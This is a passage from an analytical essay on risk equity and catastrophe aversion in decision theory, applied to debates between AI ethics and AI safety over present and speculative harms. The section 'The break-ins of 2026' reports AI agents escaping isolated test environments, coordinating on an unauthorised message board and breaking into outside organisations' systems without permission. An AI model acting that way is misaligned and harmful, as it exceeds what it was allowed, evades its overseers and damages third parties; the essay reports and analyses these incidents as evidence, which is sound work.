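Keeney used the term "risk equity" for the preference for spreading probabilities of death evenly across people. His companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), gives the practical motive. When a company builds a power plant, a small group often bears the risk while a different group gets the electricity. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected number of deaths. The US President and Vice President follow it when they take separate planes. If each plane has the same chance of crashing, flying separately doesn't change the expected number of deaths, but it makes losing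 both much less likely.

The conflict already appears with two people. Let their probabilities of dying be p₁ and p₂, and assume that the risks are independent, so that one person's death makes the other's neither more nor less likely. Then:

- the probability that both die is p₁p₂
- the probability that exactly one dies is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂
- the probability that neither dies is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂

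Now let u(0), u(1) and u(2) stand for how good a decision-maker considers an outcome with no deaths, one death and two deaths. These numbers are utilities. Multiplying each by its probability and adding up gives the expected utility, which Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, arrange in a helpful way:

Expected utility = (1 − p₁ − p₂)u(0) + (p₁ + p₂)u(1) + p₁p₂[u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

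Suppose we can move risk from one person to the other but cannot change the total, p₁ + p₂. Since the expected number of deaths is just this total, it stays fixed, and so do the first two terms of the formula. Only the product p₁p₂ can change. If s is the fixed total, then

p₁p₂ = [s² − (p₁ − p₂)²] / 4

so the product gets bigger as the gap between the two probabilities gets smaller, and it is largest when they are equal. In other words, making the risks more equal makes it more likely that both people die. (It also makes it more likely that neither does.)

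A decision-maker who always prefers the more equal distribution must therefore want p₁p₂ to be larger, which requires

u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2) > 0

This means the decision-maker is risk-prone over the number of deaths and would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one death for certain. Someone who is averse to catastrophes would choose the certain death, which requires the same expression to be negative instead of positive, so a decision-maker can't have both preferences.

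Stefánsson gives the example of a remote village with only two doctors. Under one option, the first doctor is certain to die and the second is safe. Under the other, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the first option always leaves the village with one doctor, while the second has a 25% chance of leaving it with none.

Suppose u(0) is 0 and u(1) is −1. If the village thinks losing both doctors is three times as bad as losing one, u(2) is −3. The unequal option then scores −1 and the equal option scores (0.5 × −1) + (0.25 × −3) = −1.25, so the village should let the first doctor die. If u(2) is −1.8 instead, the equal option scores −0.95 and is better. If u(2) is exactly −2, only the expected number of deaths matters, and the village has no preference. Favouring the equal option in Keeney's framework therefore requires believing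 that the second death matters less than the first, which is a strange belief to require of someone who only wants to be fair to the doctors.

The result also holds for larger groups, as long as the risks are independent. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, imagines 1,000 people among whom one death is expected. If two of them each have a 50% chance of dying and the rest are safe, at most two people die. If all 1,000 have a 1-in-1,000 chance, nobody can complain of unequal treatment, but there is about an 8% chance of three or more deaths and a tiny chance that everybody dies.

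### What people choose

Keeney showed that the two preferences conflict but did not show which of them people have. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tried to find out by asking 118 people to choose between two prospects for a group of 100. In the first, one person, not yet identified, would certainly die and the other 99 would live. In the second, each person would face an independent 1-in-100 chance of dying, which gives a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more die. Of the 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, and Hammerton and colleagues concluded that most people showed catastrophe aversion.

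The study provides little evidence about whether people value equality, because the respondents turned down a gamble on the number of deaths and weren't choosing between a fair distribution of risk and an unfair one. If the victim is unidentified because a fair lottery will pick them, everybody has a 1-in-100 chance of dying under either option, so someone who cares a great deal about equal chances could readily accept the certain death.

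Most later studies found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich report that when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Using Rheinberger and Treich's classification, I count 13 of the 19 results in their review as favouring the more catastrophic option, three as favouring the less catastrophic one, and the rest as mixed.

In one of the clearer findings, 67% of 222 London Underground passengers thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

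Fairness may explain some of these answers. Keller and Sarin also asked about 100 islanders threatened by a disease and a health officer with a limited supply of serum. The officer can give everyone a small dose, leaving each with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. Ten people die on average either way. All but one of the 53 respondents chose to share the serum equally, and people's choices almost always matched the option they called fairer. Equal sharing is technically the more catastrophic option, but only slightly, since the variance in the number of deaths is 9, compared with 8.75 if only the northerners get serum. People seem much more likely to have disliked abandoning the southerners than to have wanted a slightly wider spread of death tolls.

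Wording also affects people's choices. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a certain result and a gamble. 72% chose to save 200 people for certain when the options mentioned lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same options mentioned deaths. Most of the studies also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of what people would think about a catastrophe that could kill billions.

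### Identified and statistical victims

The doctor who is certain to die in the (1, 0) option is an identified victim, because we know before we decide who will die. Victims are statistical when we can predict how many people will die but not which people. People place more value on saving identified victims, and Rheinberger and Treich mention this as one possible reason for the answers people gave in these surveys.

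The distinction also affects how economists value safety. If 1,000 people each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $8,000 to remove it, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death. That is about the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency was using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. If one person is certain to die instead, the expected number of deaths is still one, but that person might pay everything they own to survive, and Linnerooth-Buyer points out that most people would not accept any sum as compensation for certain death.

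Present harms from AI have statistical victims as well as identified ones, so the distinction between the two doesn't separate present harms from a future catastrophe. A man whom the police arrested last week because of a false match is an identified victim, but the people they will wrongly arrest next year are still statistical. A policy that prevents future wrongful arrests can't help last week's victim, though his case may persuade people to adopt it.

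### The case for saving the most lives

Perhaps officials should ignore both preferences and save as many people as they can. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either 12 scattered deaths a year or a 1-in-100 annual chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. The accident would kill an average of 10 people a year. If the government prevents it because large accidents seem especially terrible, an average of two more people will die each year than if it had prevented the scattered deaths. A government that accepts more deaths to make risks more equal has the same problem.

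Lichtenstein, Gregory and colleagues argue in *When lives are in your hands* (1990) that someone making decisions for other people should sometimes go against those people's wishes. In a passage that Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, they find a moral duty to "save as many lives as possible" more compelling than the aim of avoiding catastrophes. A death in a plane crash is no worse for the victim than a death in a car crash, so it is hard to see why the number of others killed in the same accident should affect how much we spend to prevent it.

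I find this argument strong when

ever death is the only loss at stake, but a large disaster can also do damage that a death count leaves out. If both doctors die, some of their patients may die too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, argues that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200, and Stefánsson notes that catastrophes often destabilise the society they strike. Someone who counts these further losses can give priority to a catastrophe without valuing any victim's life more highly because others died at the same time.

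Linnerooth-Buyer has a different objection. Governments spend money on many things that don't extend anyone's life, and almost any of that money could have saved lives elsewhere. If citizens are allowed to prefer a park to a slightly lower death rate, she sees no reason to disregard their preferences about risk. This is a fair point about what governments are allowed to do, but it doesn't show that avoiding large accidents is a good use of money.

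### Where the theorem stops applying

Keeney's proof depends on the independence of the risks, and real catastrophes usually violate that assumption. Bernard and colleagues therefore consider his result of limited relevance to them. When the risks are correlated, the probability that both people die is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their deaths. For the two doctors at equal risk, this comes to 0.25 + 0.25ρ, so the chance of losing both can be anything from zero to 50%:

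| Option | Each doctor's chance of dying | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first doctor is certain to die | 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss decides which doctor dies (ρ = −1) | 50% and 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent risks (ρ = 0) | 50% and 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both die or neither does (ρ = 1) | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The coin toss gives the doctors equal chances and rules out losing both, so here equality doesn't increase the chance of catastrophe. In *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) describe a similar case with two cities in the path of a hurricane. The government can protect one city completely or share its budget between them. The probability of each possible death toll is the same either way, so sharing the budget makes the risks more equal without making a high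 death toll more likely.

New technology can also make risks both more equal and more correlated. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that makes bad drivers nearly as safe as good ones. The risks become more equal, but if a software bug crashes the system in every car on the same day, many people may die. AI systems could plausibly have the same effect wherever thousands of organisations rely on the same model.

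Another limitation is that Keeney's utilities depend only on the number of deaths. The first two rows of the table both give exactly one death, so his decision-maker must be indifferent between condemning the first doctor and tossing a coin. Anyone who cares about equal chances will prefer the coin toss. Linnerooth-Buyer adds that people may care how a risk arises. They might dislike a single draw that settles everyone's fate because they want some control over their own chances, even if they have no special aversion to large death tolls.

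Counting deaths also leaves out which groups the victims belong to. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) identifies a further concern, dispersive equity, which Gajdos and colleagues explain as a preference for spreading risks across families or neighbourhoods instead of concentrating them on a few. Dispersive equity is closer to the complaint about discriminatory policing than anything in the two-person theorem.

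Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, offer a solution. They account separately for equality before the event (whether people have equal chances of dying), equality after it (whether they share the same fate) and the loss of life itself. The two kinds of equality can favour different options. Tossing a coin between the doctors gives them equal chances but unequal fates, while an option in which both live or both die makes their fates equal too. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a family of four should fly together for much the same reason, since nobody would be left to mourn the others if the plane crashed.

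A simplified version, which ignores equality after the event, shows how this removes the inconsistency. The village still considers two deaths three times as bad as one, but it now subtracts 0.5 from the score of any option that condemns one doctor and spares the other in advance. The certain death of the first doctor then scores −1.5, the independent risks −1.25 and the coin toss −1, so the village can prefer equal chances and also be averse to losing both doctors. It still has to decide how much equality is worth, because with a penalty of 0.1 the certain death would score −1.1 and again rank above the independent risks.

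### What this means for the AI dispute

Keeney wrote about hazards such as power plants, so applying his theorem to AI is an interpretation. The theorem shows that two reasonable concerns can conflict, but not that people in AI ethics hold one and people in AI safety hold the other.

Neither community fits its supposed role very well. An extinction that kills everyone is equitable in Keeney's sense, because each person has the same chance of dying, but people in AI ethics need not favor it for that reason. They usually object to discriminatory policing because it is unjust, not only because it exposes people to unequal probabilities of harm. A safety researcher need not be averse to catastrophes as such, because the expected number of deaths may be reason enough to worry.

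The theorem also compares options with the same expected number of deaths, and nobody knows that number for AI. Stefánsson points out that Keeney's definition of a more catastrophic risk requires precise probabilities, whereas experts who estimate the chance of extinction from AI would readily admit that they are guessing. When people disagree about that chance as widely as Ana and Ben did, they have to address that disagreement before they consider the shape of the distribution.

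Chalmers's elimination test can at least remove the confusion over "concentrated". Two members of a grants committee might both want to put concentrated harms first, one thinking of wrongful arrests in a few neighbourhoods and the other of an AI failure that kills thousands of people in one day. If they stop using the word, they have to say how likely each person is to be harmed and how many people would be harmed together, and they may find that they agree. But they might still choose differently if they could fund protection against only one of two hazards with the same expected number of deaths, one that threatens a single neighbourhood year after year and one that might strike the whole country at once. They would then disagree about how much equality matters compared with avoiding a catastrophe.

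## Harm that has occurred and harm that might

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to estimate the expected number of deaths from an AI catastrophe, because the harm is speculative. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender contrast the "real harms" of AI with "theoretical apocalyptic threats" and "imaginary scenarios".

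People who call a harm theoretical, imaginary or speculative may be making any of three complaints:

- No precedent: the harm has never happened.
- No frequencies: nobody has data on how often it happens.
- No mechanism: nobody has shown how it would come about.

A harm can be open to one of these complaints and not to the others:

| Harm | Precedent | Frequencies | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor meltdown, as seen in 1950 | No | Only for the parts of a reactor | Yes |
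| A pandemic caused by a new virus | Not with this virus | Rough ones, for pandemics in general | Yes |
| Deaths from childbed fever in the 1840s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control over AI that kills millions | No | No | Disputed |

In 1950 no reactor had melted down, but physicists knew that nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and that it will melt if nothing cools it. Engineers could also estimate the chance of an accident from its parts. Suppose the main cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and the backup fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together about once in 100,000 years. (If a single flood can knock out both, the accident is much more likely than that.)

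Childbed fever is the reverse case. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, had hospital records showing that mothers died far more often in the ward where doctors delivered babies than in the one where midwives did. The deaths had already happened, but he couldn't give a mechanism that his colleagues would accept, since the germ theory of disease came later.

No catastrophic loss of control over AI has occurred, so there are no frequencies to work from, and most of the argument is about how it could happen. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species has driven another to extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that none of these applied to AI as it stood in 2023. They argue that a superintelligent system would have a reason to keep people alive because people supply its electricity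 and chips. It could do without them only if mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping all ran automatically, and each step towards that would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene. They regard extinction by AI as very unlikely but not impossible.

This argument is useful because we can learn from it what would have to change before they worried more. But a catastrophe that requires many steps could still happen, and people might not stop at the checkpoints, since companies will often have good commercial reasons to automate the next thing.

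Richards and colleagues also compare AI with an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because it is improbable. The comparison shows that calling a risk improbable is different from calling it speculative. Asteroids have hit the Earth before, astronomers can estimate how often, and people understand what a large impact would do.

### "Because they are real"

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on face recognition, holds that existing AI systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". (She also wants the term "x-risk", short for existential risk, to cover people whom AI is harming now.) Her argument seems to go like this:

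1. Existing AI systems have harmed people.
2. Hypothetical AI systems have harmed nobody, because they don't exist.
3. A system that has harmed people is more dangerous than one that has not.
4. So existing AI systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones.

Premise 1 is true. Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone* describes the arrest of Robert Williams. Police handcuffed him on his front lawn while his family watched, and he spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail because face-recognition software had misidentified him. Premise 2 is also true.

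Premise 3 is false as it stands. A lion that ate three people and then died is less dangerous than a live lion that has eaten nobody. Buolamwini could repair the premise by saying that a system that has harmed people and is still used unchanged will almost certainly harm someone again, while a hypothetical system can't harm anyone until someone builds it. That is a good reason to assign present harms a high probability, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be. She would need another premise, for example that the hypothetical catastrophe is too improbable for its size to matter. Many AI safety researchers would reject that premise, and the disagreement would then be about how probable the catastrophe is.

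An obvious reply to Buolamwini is that risk concerns the future by definition, and no policy can prevent last year's wrongful arrests. Suppose one town made 20 wrongful arrests with face recognition last year and then scrapped the software, while another has made none but will install the same software in January. All the documented harm occurred in the first town, but only the second now faces a risk. The first town's record is still the best evidence of what will happen in the second.

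The reply is correct about risk, but past harm also matters for other reasons. Williams would be owed an apology and compensation even if no police force ever used the software again. Someone who puts documented harms first may be thinking about what people are owed, and a forecast of future harm won't change their mind about that.

Buolamwini seems to take some unprecedented harms seriously. In an interview with Syed (2023), *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she describes a video of a four-legged robot with a gun on its back and worries that such machines can be fitted with face recognition. She gives no example of one that has shot the wrong person, but it is easy to see how one could, which may be why she distinguishes the robot from a superintelligence.

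### Nordmann's "if and then"

An older dispute about nanotechnology and human enhancement produced a more general case against speculation. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticizes sentences that start with a merely possible technology ("if") and end with a consequence that supposedly needs immediate attention ("then"), because by the end the technology is no longer treated as hypothetical.

One of his examples is immortality. If doctors could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This question is legitimate, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts immortality research today is complicit in murder, although nothing has happened in the meantime to make immortality more likely.

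Nordmann objects to this way of thinking partly because ethical concern is scarce, and people who debate mind-reading machines have less time for deep brain stimulation, which already alters the movements and moods of real patients. Nordmann also objects that an extrapolation can assume the breakthrough it is supposed to predict. Paralysed patients could spell words through a brain implant at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute a few years later, and according to the minutes of one workshop, the speed of natural speech might follow by 2020. Nordmann replies that choosing letters by concentrating hard isn't an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

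He doesn't object to all concern about the future. He says people worried about global warming first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and didn't have to assume any dramatic scientific breakthrough.

Nordmann also criticises an argument about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that picturing 2050 without human-level AI meant making "a big assumption", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take something seriously. He is right that being unable to rule something out does not establish how likely it is. But Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility, and human-level AI by 2050 looks much less far-fetched now than it did in 2007.

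The usual answer to Nordmann is precaution. It can make sense to prepare for something that probably won't happen, as long as the preparation costs less than

(probability of the harm) × (size of the loss) × (share of the risk that the preparation removes)

Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage, and a barrier would halve that chance. The barrier would save $5 million on average, so the city should build it if it costs $1 million, even though the city will probably stay dry either way. Ignoring futures that aren't credible is also hard in practice, because someone has to think about a future for a while to find out whether it is credible.

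One problem with precaution is that the formula needs a probability, and people can imagine disasters faster than anyone can assess them. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising the risk of extinction from AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite too, so the argument can justify almost anything. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on infinite losses, but it has less force against someone like Ben, who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill 8 billion people, because that loss is finite and the probability isn't tiny.

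The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on new technology if people make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on, although he wouldn't call the result applied ethics.

The case for waiting for better evidence depends on whether a catastrophe would give any warning. Richards and colleagues expect that people will know in advance if extinction by AI becomes a more credible threat. If they are right, waiting has little downside, but it is a terrible policy if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself.

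### Probability without a track record

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, the philosopher Thomas Rowe describes two standard accounts of probability. On the frequency account, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing tails because the share of tails approaches a half as the number of tosses grows. On the other account, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Jane may be 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow, while someone with different evidence may be 30% confident.

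To use frequencies we need a reference class, a group of similar cases to count. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, gives the example of a woman with a 10% risk of a heart attack. On the frequency account, this means that 10% of the people relevantly similar to her have one. Nobody knows which reference class fits advanced AI. We might compare it with earlier technologies, none of which has killed everyone, or with the arrival of humans among other large animals, which harmed many of them.

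A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them should happen, so we can check the forecaster's record even when we can't check a particular forecast. But a good record on elections and oil prices is limited evidence of skill at predicting AI catastrophe.

Sometimes people can justify only a range of probabilities for a harm. Suppose a foundation can afford to eliminate one of two hazards over the next decade. The first, faulty medical software, will kill about 1,000 people. The second, an AI failure, would kill 10 million, but experts can say only that its probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

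| Probability of the AI failure | Expected deaths from it | Which hazard is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | Medical software |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | AI failure |

The range includes the break-even point of 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't determine which hazard is worse. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because the answer depends on how the middle is calculated. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 2,000, which gives 5,000 expected deaths and makes the AI failure worse. The midpoint on a scale that goes up by factors of ten is about 1 in 32,000, which gives 316 expected deaths and makes the software worse.

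The foundation needs only a probability range that falls entirely on one side of the break-even point, not an exact figure. If new evidence lowered the top of the range to 1 in 20,000, the AI failure would cause at most 500 expected deaths, and the software would be the worse hazard across the whole range.

The size of the loss matters just as much. If the AI failure would kill all 8 billion people, the break-even point would fall to 1 in 8 million. That is below the bottom of the experts' range, so the AI failure would have the larger expected loss at every probability they can defend. A critic could still argue that the experts have no good reason for their lower limit, or that the foundation's money wouldn't eliminate the hazard. But a critic who accepts the range, the death toll and the effect of the money must also accept that the AI failure has the larger expected loss.

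When a range of estimates doesn't settle the ranking, people need another rule for choosing. One member of the foundation's board may want to guard against the worst outcome the experts can defend, while another prefers the option that is sure to save a thousand people. They could agree on every estimate and on what every word means, and still disagree about how to act when they don't know the odds.

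### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants experts to stop expressing their uncertainty about AI risk as a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes two measures to supplement "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.

He asks us to imagine a six-sided die. We have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

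- Belief measures the evidence in favour. We know that one side of the six has a star, so our belief in a star is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after we take away the evidence against. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, because a third of the sides we have seen have stars.

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. If we turned the die over and looked at them, all three measures would give the same number.

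For AI, Lohn suggests that each expert should divide a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is then C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C / (C + N). He uses this to show how two groups might reach probabilities 250 times apart, as sceptical and concerned forecasters did in one study, with exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

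| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

In this example, both groups think there is very little evidence for a catastrophe, but the sceptics see a lot of evidence against one, while the concerned group sees hardly any. Lohn invented the figures, and he suspects that the real groups also differ about the evidence in favour. Still, the example shows that "there is almost no evidence for this" and "this is entirely plausible" can both be true. A critic who says the first may not yet disagree with a safety researcher who says the second.

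The formula for probability is the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose we have seen only one side of the die, and it has a star. Then C is 1/6, N is 0, and the formula gives a 100% probability of rolling a star, which nobody should believe with five sides unseen.

Combining experts' estimates is also awkward, because the result depends on what each expert means by the share not assigned to catastrophe. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's total is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32, which is higher than either started with. If the rest is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined belief of only 0.042.

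Lohn admits that the methods can produce strange results and that belief and plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He advises officials to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers would show where people disagree, though officials would still have to decide how much to spend on a possible catastrophe with a belief of 0.0005 and a plausibility of 0.9985.

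### Is being at risk already a harm?

The contrast between actual and speculative harm may be less sharp than it looks, because exposing someone to a danger might harm them even if nothing comes of it. Philosophers discuss this using cases of pure risk, in which the danger never materializes and the person never learns of it. Fear and sleepless nights are certainly harms, but they don't occur in these cases because the person is unaware of the danger.

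Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that pure risk can be a harm because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and imposing such a risk damages that interest. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, appeals to autonomy. If Beth lays a trap on a path, she takes away Adam's option of walking there safely, even if he happens to go another way. Oberdiek doesn't think every risk is a harm, since a trap in a remote forest does not affect the autonomy of someone who never leaves the city.

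Rowe rejects both views. He imagines that Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who hasn't noticed, and pulls the trigger. She thinks one of the six chambers holds a bullet, which would give her a one-in-six chance of killing him, but the round is actually a blank. The risk exists only in her mind, and Rowe argues that her belief can't set back Adam's interests.

Now suppose that the danger is real. Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls. If ball 13 comes out, the gun will fire at Adam. Rowe asks when the harm would begin. It can't begin before the machine starts, since there is no risk yet, and once a ball is out the risk is over. While the balls are spinning, a perfect predictor might already know that 13 won't come up, and then someone looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm, although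 Beth wrongs him.

Stefánsson replies that Rowe has the wrong account of probability. Stefánsson takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as it is possible to know. A risk in this sense depends on facts in the world, as temperature does, so it can set back Adam's interests. If a perfect predictor can know that ball 13 won't come up, the probability was zero all along and Adam was never at risk. This answers Rowe's example, but it has a drawback: the more an ideal reasoner could know, the fewer real risks there are, and many things we ordinarily call dangerous will turn out to have been safe.

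Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, thinks the argument over whether risk is itself a harm matters less than it seems to. If a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate and no bullet fires, what she did still matters morally. Bowen argues that risk is rarely or never harmful, so something else must explain why her act matters. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, reports that most philosophers deny that exposure to risk is a harm, but defends a version of the view that unwanted risks can be harms.

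If Finkelstein is right, an AI company that takes a real chance with everyone's lives has already harmed the people who didn't want it to, whatever happens next. Part of the "speculative" harm would then be a present one. But the factual dispute would remain, because sceptics think the company's system could never have hurt anybody, which would make it like Beth's blank. People who object that AI companies impose risks without consent don't need Finkelstein's view, since they can agree with Bowen that imposing a risk may be wrong even if the risk isn't a harm.

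### Uncertainty about present harms

Present harms have already happened, but people are often unsure how many there are and what caused them. Williams's arrest was the first known case of its kind. Buolamwini told Masters of Scale that the same police department had arrested others, and that "these are the stories we know about".

Suppose journalists have found ten wrongful arrests, and that between 1% and 10% of such arrests become public. The true number is then between 100 and 1,000. Like the range for the invented AI failure, that range is wide enough to affect the ranking of priorities. But it would be much easier to narrow, because a court could order the police to open their files.

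Causes can be hard to establish as well. The software picked out Williams, but detectives decided to arrest him on that basis, so the case can count as a failure of AI, of policing or of both. Discrimination is even harder to trace. A woman rejected by a hiring program doesn't usually learn why, and a human recruiter might not have hired her either. Auditors can compare the program's treatment of thousands of applicants and show that it marks women down, and roughly how often this harms them. They still may not be able to say which women would otherwise have been hired.

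### The break-ins of 2026

Something similar to part of Yudkowsky's escape scenario happened in 2026. Until then, critics could say that an AI system acting outside its developers' control was purely hypothetical.

In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had worked together for several days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

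Anthropic then reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its own Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and entered the systems of three real organisations without permission. Anthropic later explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests had been misconfigured. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

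In these incidents, AI agents entered the systems of real outside organisations without permission, so the complaint that there is no precedent no longer holds for break-ins. The break-ins are now present harms, though their scale is far from catastrophic.

Some frequencies are available, but they depend heavily on the reference class. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents but at first missed a fourth, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second. Neither rate measures how often an agent would break in if it had the chance, because agents may have had no such chance in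 most of the 481 million transcripts. The missed incident is also a reason to doubt that the count is complete.

The incidents are evidence about one of several steps that might lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks that a catastrophe would require agents to break into outside systems, stay undetected, gain control of something that can kill on a large scale, and defeat people's attempts to stop them. Before 2026, she put the chances of these steps at 10%, 10%, 1% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The chance of all four was therefore 1 in 100,000. The incidents lead her to raise the first figure to nearly 100%, which makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, at about 1 in 10,000. Her estimate is still low because she has learned little about the other three steps. A colleague who had always expected break-ins would have no reason to change his estimate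 because they occurred.

The circumstances also limit what we can infer. Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards because the testers wanted to see what they could do, and Claude had wrong information about the simulation, which may have affected its behaviour. But the companies running these tests knew they were dealing with capable systems, and Anthropic found its incidents by going back through old transcripts. This is some evidence against the view that people will notice each checkpoint as they reach it.

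METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, wants deeper investigations of such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR wants answered, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If an unusual fault in one training run caused the misbehaviour, developers may be able to remove the fault, and the researcher can leave her other three figures unchanged. If ordinary training to succeed at difficult tasks produces the same behaviour, she should probably raise some of them too.

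## Unjust distribution and total loss

Keeney's theorem is about how evenly a hazard spreads the probability of death. The usual complaint in AI ethics is the more specific one that the harm falls on people who are already treated badly.

### Unequal error rates

A famous piece of evidence for that complaint is now old. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. (Police use face recognition for a different task, which is to find out who someone is.) Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the portraits by sex and skin type and compared the error rates:

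| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The overall error rate also depends on who is in the test. In a collection released by the US government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. With that mix of people and the same error rate for each group, Microsoft's program would have had an overall error rate of about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

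According to *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up to the study, all three companies released new versions of their programs within seven months, and by August 2018 the programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

Tests of software that police use have also found differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the program British police use to search a national database of custody photographs. The laboratory searched for people who were not in its test database, so any match was a mistake. At one setting, the program returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. A stricter setting produced no false matches, but the program then missed about 8% of the people who were in the database.

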